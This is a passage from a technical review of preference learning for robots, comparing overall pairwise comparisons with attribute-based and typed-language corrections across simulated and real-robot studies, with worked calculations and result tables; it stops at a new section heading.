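| Overall pairs between clips with known attributes | The preferred levels, and how much each attribute matters | How much of one attribute the user would trade for another |
| Attribute comparisons | Nothing about the user's wishes | Nothing about the user's wishes |
| "More" or "less" for each attribute | The preferred levels, but not how much each attribute matters | The direction only |
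| "Slightly" or "much" | The preferred levels in fewer answers, if the learner knows what the words mean | The direction, and perhaps the strength of the wish |

Even overall pairs can't always reveal a person's full ideal point. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (2020) proves that they can do so only if every attribute affects that person's choices. If the robot's owner doesn't care about step size, no number of pairs will reveal her preferred step size, but a wrong guess will matter little to her. If asked directly whether she wants longer or shorter steps, she might give an arbitrary answer that the learner treats as a real preference.

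### Why a single pooled score has no dials

A reward function fitted to overall preferences between pairs of outputs gives each output a single number. A robot can raise that number by walking more softly or by taking shorter steps, and a user can't tell from the number which it did. A user who wants only softer steps therefore has no input that adjusts softness alone.

Pooling labels from many people can also hide disagreement among them. Suppose 60 users out of 100 want softness 7 and 40 want softness 2. When they compare clips at those two levels, 60% of the labels favor the softer one, and the Bradley-Terry model fits a score gap of 0.41. The score makes a sharp division look like a mild preference, and an agent that maximizes it will walk softly for everyone. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a score fitted this way ranks outputs by Borda count, which is an output's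 average rate of winning against the alternatives.

The output with the higher win rate can have the lower average reward. Suppose 60 people gain 1 unit from output A over output B and always pick A, while 40 people gain 10 units from B over A and always pick B. A wins most comparisons, but B gives the higher average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences alone.

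*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives three possible explanations for an even split between two outputs in anonymous labels: everyone is choosing at random, two groups want opposite things, or nobody has a preference but the form forces a choice. Only the second calls for an adjustable setting. A researcher can detect it by asking the same people the same questions twice. If different people disagree on 50% of questions and individuals contradict themselves on 10%, lasting differences between people explain the gap of 40 percentage points. This calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from their tastes, so someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it would appear to have a firm preference. Letting people abstain reveals how many have no preference.

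This problem comes from pooling labels across people, which overall pairwise comparisons don't require. If each label records who gave it, the method of Canal and colleagues can fit a separate ideal point for each person.

### Qualities that nobody can name

The 64-target example doesn't show the main advantage of overall pairs, because it assumes that the user cares only about softness and step size. If she also dislikes a slight limp, six "more/less" answers won't correct it, but her preference between two clips with the same softness and step size could reveal that dislike. The preference would also show that the vocabulary is missing an attribute, since the known attributes predict a tie. She can give it without agreeing with the builders on what counts as a limp.

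Jamieson and Nowak's test on 100 audio signals suggests how much a small set of dimensions can miss. They placed the signals in a two-dimensional space fitted to people's similarity judgments, then used it to predict which of two signals people had judged closer to a third. The predictions were wrong for 23% of pairs, and adding a third dimension lowered this only to 21%. Some of the errors may reflect inconsistent human judgments, and the dimensions were fitted rather than taken from a list of named attributes.

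### Wrong answers and wrong reasons

One wrong answer can make the search for one of 64 targets fail. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all six are right only 53% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises the success rate to 84%, but requires 18 answers. Repetition works only if the errors are independent. Jamieson and Nowak also consider a person who gives the same wrong answer every time, and they suggest asking about other items that should rank between the two being compared.

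A choice among more options can carry more information even when some answers are wrong. If 10% of answers are wrong, a two-way choice carries at most 0.53 bits, while an eight-way choice carries up to 2.25 bits if the errors are spread evenly over the seven wrong options.

Mistakes about reasons can be more damaging. The theory of discriminative feature feedback studies them in classification, where a teacher names a feature but gives no size, so it comes close to isolating the effect of naming. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, describe the procedure:

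1. The learner labels a new item and points to an earlier item with the same label. It might call a horse a zebra because it resembles an earlier zebra.
2. If the label is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and names a feature that separates the two items, such as stripes.
3. The learner uses the feature to narrow its rule for zebras.

Suppose the items fall into $m$ groups, and any two groups with different labels can be separated by a single feature, which may differ from pair to pair. Then the learner makes at most about $m^2$ mistakes, however many features exist.

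*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives an extreme example. Each item is an endless string of zeros and ones, and its label is the digit at one hidden position. With labels alone, an adversary who chooses the items can force a mistake in every round forever. With explanations, the learner makes only one mistake, because the teacher then names the hidden position. Few real explanations reveal the whole rule, so the example shows the possible benefit of naming a feature rather than the typical one.

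In the same theory, bad explanations can greatly increase a learner's mistakes. If a learner would make at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect teacher, a method from Bar Oz and colleagues makes at most $(k+1)d + k$ when the teacher errs in $k$ rounds. For $d = 10$ and $k = 5$, the limit rises from 10 to 65, and they prove that in the worst case no method can do much better. When a teacher gives only labels, each additional error eventually adds little more than one mistake. Errors can do more harm when the teacher also gives explanations because the learner may store a wrongly labeled item and keep citing it, which makes every feature the teacher names in reply irrelevant.

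The worst case isn't typical, though. For items that fall into $m$ groups and a teacher who makes $k$ errors, *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) proves a limit of $m(m-1) + mk$ mistakes. With five groups, that is 20 mistakes plus 5 for each teacher error. Dasgupta and Sabato's method waits to change a rule until the teacher has named the same feature more often than errors alone could explain. A robot could likewise wait for several requests for softness before treating it as a lasting preference, but it would then need more answers.

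### Choosing informative questions

A question is useful when the learner cannot predict the answer but the user can give it with confidence. In the 64-target search, a pair with softness levels 4 and 5 leaves the learner unsure but may be too similar for the user to judge. Levels 1 and 8 have the same midpoint, so an error-free user would split the targets in the same way. But Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that very different items are also hard to compare. Their method centers each pair on the current estimate of the target and places the two items a moderate distance apart along the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain. For corrections in words, Hirota and colleagues likewise choose single clips for which the learner is unsure what the user will say but expects her to be sure.

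Better questions cannot make up for a difference that the person fails to notice. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard because the outputs are about equally good from pairs that are hard because an important difference is hidden. Both produce labels near 50-50, and the Bradley-Terry model treats both as small differences in reward. If $\delta$ is the true difference and $\beta$ measures how much attention the person gives to it, the number of labels needed to find out which output is better is proportional to $1/(\beta^2\delta^2)$. Halving the attention therefore quadruples the number of labels. In data on perceptual comparisons, Xing found that people's sensitivity to differences varied sixfold, which implies a 36-fold range in the number of labels needed.

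Naming an attribute might help in a way that the number of possible answers doesn't reflect. A person asked "which walks more softly?" knows to listen to the feet, which could raise $\beta$ for softness but perhaps make them less likely to notice a limp.

A learner can also choose which type of feedback to ask for. Jeon and colleagues select the type with the highest expected information gain. In their tests, demonstrations were best at the start, when the learner knew little about the reward, and overall comparisons of pairs were best later for fine-tuning. A learner could use the same calculation to decide when to ask for a named correction and when to show a pair.

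## Control tasks with scripted or automatic feedback

In a simulator, a program can give feedback in place of the user. Researchers give it an exact target, and it compares each clip with that target and always replies correctly. This lets them count how many answers a method needs over many trials. Guan and colleagues tested relative behavioral attributes this way. They built two systems, RBA-Global and RBA-Local, which accept the same corrections ("softer", "shorter steps") but learn different reward functions.

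### RBA-Global: a reward with the target as an input

RBA-Global begins with an attribute-strength model trained on clips that its builders have ranked. The model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. It takes the attribute as an input, either as a position in a fixed list or as a numerical encoding of a written description, so one network covers all the attributes. Running it once per attribute turns a clip into a list of strengths, such as −1.0 for softness and 1.0 for step size.

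A list of strengths describes behavior but doesn't produce any. The robot also needs a reward that rises as its behavior approaches the user's target vector. Guan and colleagues train this second network without further human labels:

1. The program draws three clips at random from the recorded behavior.
2. It treats the strengths of the first clip as the target vector.
3. It calculates the straight-line distance from that target to each of the other two clips.
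4. It labels the closer clip as preferred, or gives no label if the distances are nearly equal.
5. It trains the reward on these labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, with the target vector as an extra input.

Suppose the target is −1.5 for softness and 2.0 for step size. Clip A scores −1.0 and 1.0, so its distance from the target is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1.0^2}$, or about 1.12. Clip B scores −1.5 and 0.5, a distance of 1.5. The program ranks A higher, although B matches the target softness exactly. If the target step size were 0, A would still be 1.12 away but B only 0.5, so the program would rank B higher. The network therefore has to learn how the ranking of the same two clips changes with the target. Because the distance uses raw scores, an attribute with widely spread scores affects the ranking more than one with closely grouped scores.

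Guan and colleagues considered giving the target vector directly to a policy as input, or rewarding the agent only at the end of an episode according to its distance from the target. They found the end-of-episode reward generally hard to optimize, and chose a reward at every step because many planning and reinforcement learning methods can maximize it.

When a user asks for softer steps, the halving search changes the softness entry of the target vector and leaves the step-size entry unchanged. It stays within the range of strengths in the recorded clips, so it can't go beyond the softest clip. The system could extrapolate, but then it would no longer be halving a known range.

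### RBA-Local: a reward for one small edit

RBA-Local does not use strength scores. Its reward function takes the clip the user has just watched (the anchor), the attribute she named, and the direction she asked for. The reward should be highest for behavior that differs from the anchor by a small but noticeable amount in that attribute and hardly at all in the others.

To train the reward, the builders pick pairs of clips in which the second shows the desired change in the attribute from the first. The program draws other clips at random and trains the reward to rank the builders' second clip above them. These random clips may change the attribute too much, barely change it, or change a different attribute. In use, the agent looks for the behavior with the highest reward and shows it to the user. If she wants further change, that behavior becomes the next anchor for comparison.

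RBA-Local handles one attribute at a time, so it can in principle take on new ones indefinitely. RBA-Global needs a target vector with an entry for every attribute, and that vector can't keep growing. But RBA-Local moves more slowly toward a distant target. On a scale with 16 noticeable levels, moving from the middle to one end takes about eight small edits, while a search that halves the range each time finds any level in four answers. Training data for RBA-Local are also harder to collect, because it needs pairs of clips that differ by the right amount in only one respect, while RBA-Global can learn from any varied set of clips.

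### Four domains and a scripted user

Guan and colleagues tested both systems on nine attributes in four simulated domains:

| Domain | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Walker, a two-legged household robot | Step size; softness of movement |
| Manipulator, an arm lifting an object | Speed; instability |
| Lane change, a car on a highway | Sharpness of steering; distance to the following vehicle |
| Snake, which crawls by bunching and stretching its body | Width of the bends; compression; speed |

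In the second domain, the researchers added controlled random noise to the arm's motion to imitate the instability of a child or an elderly person lifting something heavy. The lane-change system learned from images, while the others learned from the simulator's variables.

The researchers made the recorded clips with hand-programmed motions or with reinforcement learning on carefully designed rewards. They used formulas in place of human judgment. The formula for softness, for example, used how fast the feet moved and landed. A real owner would listen to the footsteps, might disagree with the formula, and might press "more" by mistake. Every scripted user's target was a combination of attributes the system had already learned, so the experiments didn't test requests outside that vocabulary.

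Each method had to reach 20 targets per domain, none of them present in the recordings. A trial succeeded when the behavior came within a set tolerance of the target. The tolerance divided each attribute's range into roughly five to ten bands. The conference version of the paper limits the attribute methods to 30 corrections and the overall-pair baseline to 500 answers. The 2023 workshop version by Guan and colleagues gives a single limit of 500 but reports the same results.

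For every method, the program responded to each answer by searching a large set of clips for the one with the highest reward, rather than training the robot again. The clips came from the same policies that had produced the recordings. This saved much computation, but the experiments therefore tested whether the right behavior got the highest reward in a set of well-formed behaviors. A reinforcement learning algorithm might instead find strange behavior that a flawed reward scores highly.

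### Success rates and numbers of answers

Each cell gives the share of the 20 targets reached, then the average number of answers in the successful trials.

| Method | Lane change | Manipulator | Snake | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBA-Global | 95%; 4.0 | 100%; 2.8 | 85%; 4.2 | 100%; 3.8 |
| RBA-Global, attributes described in words | 100%; 3.1 | 100%; 2.5 | 80%; 6.4 | 95%; 3.8 |
| RBA-Local | 70%; 7.1 | 70%; 12.2 | 55%; 6.5 | 95%; 5.5 |
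| RBA-Local, attributes described in words | 90%; 5.8 | 80%; 10.8 | 60%; 4.2 | 90%; 5.2 |
| Overall pairs | 100%; 162.3 | 60%; 159.5 | 5%; not given | 100%; 84.6 |

Overall pairs reached every target in the lane-change and walker domains, more than RBA-Local managed in either. RBA-Global's benefit there was to reduce effort, by a factor of about 41 for lane changes and 23 for the walker. In the snake domain, however, overall pairs reached only one target out of 20, while RBA-Global reached 17. The snake is the only domain with three attributes, though one extra attribute may not explain so large a drop.

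The averages leave out failed trials, which makes unreliable methods look quicker than they are. In the manipulator domain, the average of 159.5 answers for overall pairs covers only the 12 successful trials. Counting the eight failures at 500 answers each raises it to about 296. Counting RBA-Local's failures at its limit of 30 corrections raises its average from 12.2 to 17.6.

Describing attributes in words made no consistent difference. The largest gap was for RBA-Local on lane changes, where the success rates were 70% and 90%. These rates represent 14 and 18 successes out of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

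RBA-Global needed about as many answers as an ideal halving search would. This comparison assumes that targets are spread evenly over each attribute's range, the agent produces exactly the strength requested, and the user corrects one attribute at a time until the behavior is within half a band of the target. With five bands, the ideal search takes an average of 1.25 answers per attribute, because some targets are close enough to the midpoint to need no correction. With ten bands, it takes 1.9. Two attributes would therefore need 2.5 to 3.9 answers, and three would need 3.8 to 5.8. The observed averages were 2.5 to 4.0 with two attributes, and 4.2 and 6.4 with three.

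At this level of precision, letting RBA-Global's users ask for "slightly" or "much" more would have saved them at most one or two answers per target. An experiment on the value of stating the size of a change would therefore need finer targets or more attributes.

### Failures at the extremes and at finer precision

Both systems failed more often when the target was near the end of a range, such as a very soft or very reckless walk. In one RBA-Global trial, the search raised the target score for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the robot's steps did not get longer because the search had reached the end of its range and stalled. In the lane-change domain, the car did not leave more distance to the vehicle behind when steering very gently. RBA-Local sometimes returned the anchor clip unchanged, as when the user asked for softer movement from a walker that was taking very long steps.

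Guan and colleagues first blamed the strength model, which seemed to give nearly equal scores to behaviors at the two extremes. For the workshop version, they checked RBA-Global's two networks separately. The strength scores rose steadily with the formulas' values, even at the ends of the range, so the fault lay mainly in the reward that takes the target as an input. That reward has to learn a different order of clips for every possible target, whereas the strength model learns only one order per attribute.

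The reward trains on labels that the program generates itself, so improving it calls for a better network or training method, as Guan and colleagues suggest. If the strength model had been at fault, more attribute comparisons from the builders might have fixed it.

They also repeated the test with five to ten times as many bands. Averaged over the four domains, the success rate fell from 95% to 66% for RBA-Global, from 73% to 35% for RBA-Local, and from 66% to 23% for overall pairs. When it succeeded, RBA-Global needed 6.8 to 8.0 answers, compared with about 287 for overall pairs in the lane-change and walker domains. In the manipulator domain, the average for overall pairs dropped from 160 answers to 81, but only because just three of 20 trials succeeded.

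Guan and colleagues expected the loss because they were asking for finer control than the training data covered. For RBA-Local, the new tolerance was smaller than the smallest change the builders had marked as noticeable. Attribute feedback still took less effort at this precision, but even the better method missed a third of the targets.

### When the builders' labels pay for themselves

RBA-Global's few answers per target depend on work the builders did first. To learn two attributes at once, it needed about 200 labelled clips and the order among them. Let $L$ be the cost of that work, $a$ the number of answers per target with attributes, and $b$ the number with overall pairs. After $n$ targets in the same domain, attributes are cheaper if

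$$L + an < bn, \quad\text{or}\quad n > \frac{L}{b-a}$$

If labelling one clip takes as much effort as giving one answer, then $L = 200$. For the walker, $200/(84.6 - 3.75)$ is about 2.5, so the saving begins with the third target. For lane changes and the manipulator, the ratio is about 1.3, so the saving begins with the second. The count would start again in a new domain with new attributes.

But a labelled clip and a preference answer are different units. An overall preference answer is one judgment about two clips, while a clip's place in an order may rest on many judgments, depending on how the builders produce the order. If each clip appears in only one pair per attribute, 200 clips need 100 comparisons for softness and 100 for step size, or 200 in total. If the builders sort all 200 clips completely, they need at least $\log_2(200!)$, or about 1,245, yes-or-no comparisons for each attribute.

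| How the builders' work is counted | Cost | Saving begins, walker | Saving begins, lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 labelled clips, or one pair per clip and attribute | 200 | 3rd target | 2nd target |
| A complete sort on two attributes | About 2,490 | 31st target | 16th target |

The strength model probably doesn't need a complete sort, so the effort required likely falls between these rows. In the experiments, formulas ordered the clips, so nobody had to order them by hand.

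RBA-Local also needed about 200 items, but each was a pair of clips chosen to show a small change. Guan and colleagues caution against comparing the two numbers. A builder would probably spend longer finding such a pair than ranking a clip.

### A baseline without the vocabulary

To strengthen the overall-pair baseline, Guan and colleagues gave it the same stock of clips to choose from, tried several ways of picking questions, experimented with reusing rewards from earlier targets, and reported the best result. They didn't give it the attribute-strength model. The baseline had to learn both which aspects of a motion mattered and which levels the user wanted from a few dozen or a few hundred choices, while RBA-Global already had a scale for each attribute. The gap between 4 answers and 162 therefore measures the combined value of the vocabulary and the type of answer.

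Newer work narrows this gap in the evidence. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) still has people compare pairs by overall preference, but it chooses the questions using earlier teaching data. A person first teaches the robot, attending to some features of the task and neglecting others. The robot then works out from that data which features remain uncertain and aims its questions at those. In simulation, this beat standard active learning from pairs by up to 30.8% when few questions were allowed. Comparing RBA-Global with a baseline of this kind would have been a stronger test.

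Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, tested the effect of naming attributes more directly. People watched two videos of a robot arm and judged which was better on each of several named axes, such as speed or hygiene. A second group of policies learned from single overall judgments. Because one pair of videos yields several labels on the first plan, the researchers also ran a version of the baseline with extra pairs, to make the number of labels equal. (For folding shorts this would have cost too much, so they gave the baseline more labelling time instead.)

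On four tasks with real robots, policies trained on the named axes succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 34% for policies trained on overall pairs. The extra labels had raised the baseline by only one percentage point. One of the four tasks was to put a cube in whichever of three bowls the user chose, and a policy trained on a single overall score has no input for that choice. Without this task, the averages are 73% and 39%, so the named axes still helped considerably on the other three tasks.

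Results in simulation were less clear. When the robot had to put two objects in the right containers in the right order, policies trained on named axes succeeded 84% of the time and those trained on overall pairs with matched labels 79%, a difference well within the margin of error. Torne and colleagues also averaged the named-axis scores into one and trained a policy by a different method, which weighted good examples more heavily. That policy succeeded only 18% of the time, far below the policies trained on overall pairs, so good labels were evidently not enough without a suitable training method. Because the labels in this study compare finished clips, it provides evidence about naming an attribute but leaves open whether users gain from stating a direction or a size.

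Keeping the axes separate also helped the policy combine attributes that did not appear together in the recordings. In a task of placing a nut on one of two pegs, the recordings included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. Given a request for high speed and the right peg together, the policy trained on named axes placed the nut in about a third less time than the policy trained on overall pairs with matched labels.

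### Graded requests on an evenly spaced scale

RBA-Global's scores are reliable only as an order, so "slightly" has no fixed size on its scale. Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, built a more even scale. Their network compresses each recorded demonstration into a single number $z$, and training pushes the gaps between these numbers to match the physical differences between the demonstrations:

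$$|z_i - z_j| \approx \beta\, d(\xi_i, \xi_j)$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between the robot's states at matching moments of demonstrations $\xi_i$ and $\xi_j$, and $\beta$ is a learned constant. A policy then takes $z$ as an input. Humans or a language model only need to describe the two ends of the scale, such as the lightest and the firmest wipe.

When the robot is in use, a language model, GPT-4o mini, reads the user's request and picks a new value of $z$. The researchers instructed it to move $z$ by about 10–20% of the range for "slightly more" and by 30–40% for "much more". This is graded feedback, but the researchers decided what the size words mean. If a user means a smaller change by "slightly", the robot will overshoot.

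Robledo and colleagues tested the system on wiping a table in simulation and on folding a T-shirt with a real arm. A second copy of GPT-4o mini simulated the user. They measured how far the robot's final style was from the target and compared their system with policies that take the wording of the request directly as input. Those policies did about as well when every style in the training data had a label, but much worse when only the two extreme styles did. The even spacing improved accuracy substantially for folding but made little difference for wiping, where a few joints control the pressure.

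Starting from the tightest fold, the researchers also asked five times for the cloth to be folded "a bit more loosely than before". Their system loosened the fold a little each time. The policies that took the request directly as input soon settled at one tightness, even when the prompt included a description of the previous fold. They settled at a similar tightness when asked to fold more tightly. These policies' language encoder gave "more tightly" and "more loosely" nearly the same representation, so the policies received almost the same input for opposite requests.

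The even scale worked with so few labels partly because the demonstrations in each task varied in only one style. Guan and colleagues had tried to discover attributes without labels in the lane-change clips, which vary in two styles, but the method they used grouped similar-looking clips without putting them in a meaningful order. Robledo and colleagues leave requests that combine styles, such as "wipe firmly but slowly", for future work. They also did not compare requests that specify the size of a change with requests that specify only its direction, so the value of adding a word like "slightly" remains untested here.

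### Carrying labels over to new tasks

Builders' labels would be worth more if they carried over to new tasks. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, studied this with a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Their attributes have two levels each, such as grasping an object low or high, and the user requests a level by name. Neither level is better than the other. The method has two stages:

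1. On tasks with labels, the model learns to carry out a requested level and also to recognize which level a demonstration shows.
2. On a new task without labels, a frozen copy of the recognizer labels the demonstrations, and the policy trains on them with those labels added to the instruction.

The researchers trained on eight tasks for each of five attributes and then moved to a new combination of objects. The recognizer labelled 96.4% of the new demonstrations correctly. After training on the new task, the policy followed the requested level in 83.8% of trials, compared with 59.4% for a policy trained on the new demonstrations without labels. The two policies completed the task about equally often.

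Tests on two of the attributes show that fine-tuning can weaken a model's existing ability to follow requests. Before any training on the new task, the policy followed requests for grasp height 88% of the time but completed only 85% of the tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on unlabelled demonstrations raised task completion to 95% but cut the rate of following requests to 50%, no better than chance. The demonstrations showed both low and high grasps under the same instruction, so nothing in the data connected the request with the movement. With self-generated labels, the policy completed 95% of the tasks and followed 90% of the requests. When those labels were shuffled, it followed only 55% of the requests, so adding preference words to the instruction was not enough.

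Hong and colleagues then combined two attributes, the height at which the robot releases an object and where it places it. They ran 160 simulated trials, 40 scenes under each of four commands:

| Training on the new task | Followed both requests | Completed the task | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| Demonstrations without labels | 42.5% | 90.6% | 40.0% |
| Shuffled labels | 24.4% | 91.9% | 21.9% |
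| Self-generated labels | 93.8% | 90.6% | 88.8% |

The 93.8% is impressive next to 42.5% for plain fine-tuning, and since both policies completed the task equally often, the difference lies in how they did it. Two features made the test easier. The recognizer labelled every demonstration correctly, and all four combinations of height and place appeared in training, whereas Torne and colleagues' policy had to combine a speed and a peg that never appeared together in the recordings.

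The method also worked on a real robot arm when the new tasks differed more from the training tasks. The robot learned to pass near or far from an obstacle while carrying objects, then had to do so while pushing a bowl. It also learned direct and bank shots in air hockey, then had to use them in billiards. It followed 37 of 40 requests, compared with 21 for a policy trained on the new task without labels.

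These scores are coarser than RBA-Global's. A release counted as high if the object had risen more than 12.45 cm, whether it passed that threshold by a millimeter or by 10 cm, so the scores can't reveal miscalibration. The experiments also had no comparison group trained on overall pairs. The experiments do show that labels for named levels can preserve control while a robot learns a new task. This would let builders use the same labels for many tasks, if the new demonstrations contain the same kinds of variation.

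## Studies in which people give or judge the feedback

Unlike scripted users, people misjudge small differences and need time to answer, so studies with people have to measure effort and consistency as well as success. People's roles also vary between studies. In the work on typed requests, people made the requests, but formulas supplied the attribute labels. For the AlignDiff system of Dong and colleagues, people supplied the labels and judged the finished behavior, but the researchers chose the targets instead of taking them from users' corrections.

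### Typed requests as arrows in a learned space

Guan and colleagues' users could choose only from a menu of attributes. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, let people type requests such as "move farther from the stove". The system has to learn what change in movement these words describe before it can use a request to learn about the user. It is trained on pairs of clips, each with a sentence describing how the second clip differs from the first. The sentence compares an attribute of the two clips and doesn't express a preference, so "move faster" is a correct label whenever the robot moves faster in the second clip.

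A neural network converts each clip into a point $\phi$ in a space with many dimensions. T5, a pretrained language model, converts each sentence into an arrow $\psi$ in the same space. Training adjusts both until the arrow for a sentence points roughly from A to B. The penalty for each set is

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\psi \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)}}$$

The penalty is again Bradley-Terry, with $\psi \cdot \phi$ as the score. Each sentence therefore defines its own scale of attribute strength, measured by how far a clip lies along the sentence's vector.

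Suppose the space had only two dimensions, speed and distance from the stove, and the arrow for "move faster" were (1, 0). Clip A is at (0.2, 0.5) and clip B at (0.6, 0.4). Their strengths for "move faster" are 0.2 and 0.6, so the formula gives the label a probability of 0.60 and a penalty of 0.51. Moving B to a speed of 0.9 would reduce the penalty to 0.40. In the real system, the dimensions have no such names.

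A further penalty keeps the points within a distance of about 1 from the center and gives every arrow a length close to 1. "Slightly faster" and "much faster" would therefore get arrows of nearly equal length, so in practice the feedback conveys the direction of a requested change but not its size.

To learn what a user wants, the system shows her one clip and reads her request. It adds the arrow to the clip's point, which gives the position of an imagined clip with the requested improvement. If she watches clip A and types "move faster", the imagined clip is at (1.2, 0.5). No real clip needs to exist there, and this point is in fact outside the region where training places real clips. The reward function then learns from two kinds of comparison:

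- The imagined clip should score higher than the one she watched.
- It should also score higher than the imagined clips that other requests would have produced, such as "move farther from the stove", since she could have asked for those.

If the reward were a weighted sum of speed and distance, the first comparison would push the speed weight above zero, and the second would push the speed weight above the distance weight. In simulation, rewards trained on both kinds of comparison did better than rewards trained on either alone.

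Yang and colleagues first tested the space itself, on simulated robot arms. For clips and sentences kept out of training, the arrow pointed to the correct side in 84.9% of cases when the arm lifted a cube and 82.9% when it pressed a button, compared with 50% for guessing. When they left T5 unchanged and trained only the network for clips, accuracy fell to 76% and 73%.

The test also covered only new wordings of known attributes. GPT-3.5 expanded a short list of commands into more than 600 sentences for each task, and the researchers matched these sentences to clips using formulas they wrote for a handful of attributes, such as height and speed. A request about some other attribute would still get an arrow, but nothing in training would have made it point the right way.

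### Ten people, a spoon and a pan

For the study with people, Yang and colleagues used a real robot arm in front of a small kitchen set. The arm had to take a spoon from a hook on the wall while avoiding a pan on the stove. Ten people each typed 20 requests and made 20 choices between pairs of clips. Half started with the requests and half with the choices. The system drew the clips at random from a set of 32. After every five answers, it showed the clip that its learned reward ranked highest, and the person rated that clip from 1 to 5.

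Over the 20 answers, the clips chosen from typed requests got significantly better ratings. Typed requests also scored 23.9% higher on average on a questionnaire afterwards, which covered how quickly the robot adapted, how noticeable its learning was, and how the learning affected people's experience and trust. This figure therefore reflects their impression of the process more than the quality of the final movement.

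Even with typing included, typed requests also took 11.3% less time per answer than choices between pairs. This saving is modest, given that people watched one clip per question instead of two, and it suggests that most of the benefit came from what each answer contained.

The study had only ten participants, and the average rating for typed requests fell between the fifth and tenth answers. The same people had just finished another experiment, in which they improved a single movement with up to ten typed corrections, so they had practice with typed feedback but not with the other form. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version that the earlier experiment may have biased the later one.

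The comparison is fair only if both learners had the same information about the clips. Neither paper says outright that the learner trained on overall pairs used the learned space, but both imply that it did, because their formula for a reward function's predictions takes points in that space as input. If so, the study separates the effect of the type of answer from that of the shared vocabulary, which Guan and colleagues' experiments did not do. In that case, the benefit of typed requests comes from naming an attribute and giving a direction, though the study doesn't show how much each contributes. The benefit also looks much smaller than the 23-fold and 41-fold reductions in the number of answers needed in Guan and colleagues' simulations, although ratings from ten people are hard to compare with counts of answers.

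Hirota and colleagues added a study with another ten people, in which the system sometimes chose informative clips instead of random ones. Questionnaire scores were 8.31% higher with chosen clips, but ratings of the resulting movements did not improve significantly. This may be because there were only 32 clips to choose from. Any two selections of 20 different clips share at least eight, so careful selection couldn't change the questions much.

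### Attribute labels from a crowd

Dong and colleagues collected attribute comparisons from people rather than formulas. They hired 100 crowd workers to label short clips of three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. For each attribute, a worker chose the left clip, the right clip, or "equal". This produced 4,000 labeled pairs per robot.

The walker had five attributes, including "humanness", meaning how much its movement resembles a person's. To check consistency, the researchers asked three of the workers to label the same 100 pairs. They also trained strength models on different numbers of pairs and tested the models' predictions on 800 others:

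| Walker attribute | All three workers agreed | Agreed, leaving out ties | Model correct, 3,200 training pairs | Model correct, 800 training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 84% | 99% | 92.5% | 91.8% |
| Torso height | 77% | 91% | 92.7% | 91.4% |
| Stride length | 81% | 93% | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| Leg preference | 79% | 97% | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Humanness | 72% | 86% | 87.6% | 79.3% |

Leaving out ties raised agreement sharply. People mostly agreed about which clip showed more of an attribute, but disagreed about whether the difference was large enough to count. For a learner that uses only the order of clips, this is less harmful than disagreement about which clip shows more. Humanness had the lowest agreement and was the only attribute for which extra labels clearly helped.

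The instructions linked humanness and stride length. For both attributes, workers had to give the lower rank to a robot that was falling or shaking. A robot that took long strides but wobbled would therefore rank lower on stride length, and the strength model could learn to treat wobbling as a sign of short strides.

Dong and colleagues' strength model scores a clip as a whole, while Guan and colleagues' model adds up scores for single moments. Dong and colleagues rescaled their model's scores so that the weakest example of an attribute in the recordings gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. The model then labels all the recorded behavior, so people need to compare only a small part of it.

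### Planning toward a target

The planner receives a target vector and a mask, which is a list of ones and zeros marking the attributes that matter. A user who wants a fast walker and doesn't care about its posture would set the mask to 1 for speed and 0 for torso height. Replacing the torso-height target with 0 would not work, because 0 means the lowest torso in the data and the robot would crouch. The system therefore converts each target level into a code first, and the mask then blanks out the codes for attributes that don't matter. When Dong and colleagues used plain zeros instead, the walker's matching score fell from 0.621 to 0.544. (This score is the area under the error curve, and higher is better.)

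The planner is a diffusion model, a kind of network better known for generating images. It works as follows:

1. In training, the program adds random noise to recorded movements, and the network learns to predict the noise from the noisy movement, the attribute strengths and the mask. The program hides attributes at random, so the network also learns to predict without any target.
2. In use, the planner starts with several stretches of pure noise and fixes only the robot's present state.
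3. It removes the noise in 10 or 20 steps. At each step it makes one prediction with the target and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them.
4. The strength model scores the finished plans, and the planner picks the one closest to the target. The robot carries out the first action, and the process starts again.

The exaggeration in step 3 follows the formula

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_{\text{target}} - w\,\epsilon_{\text{none}}$$

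Dong and colleagues set $w$ to 1.5. If the prediction is 0.4 with the target and 0.2 without it, the planner uses 2.5 × 0.4 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. A larger $w$ makes the robot switch behavior faster, but can also produce plans that the robot cannot carry out. Planning is also slow, taking 0.29 seconds per action, or about 29 seconds for the 100 actions in a three-second clip.

Users can also type requests. A language model matches each request to the most similar sentence in a stored list, and that sentence specifies which attribute to change and in which direction. "Faster" then moves the speed target halfway to 1, and "slower" cuts it in half. Opposite requests therefore don't cancel out. Starting from 0.5, "faster" raises the target to 0.75, and "slower" then lowers it to 0.375. The user can't specify the size of a change, which depends on the current level. Even so, a person got the walker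 across gaps and past obstacles that were absent from its training data by giving instructions about speed, torso height and stride length.

### Matching scores and human sorting

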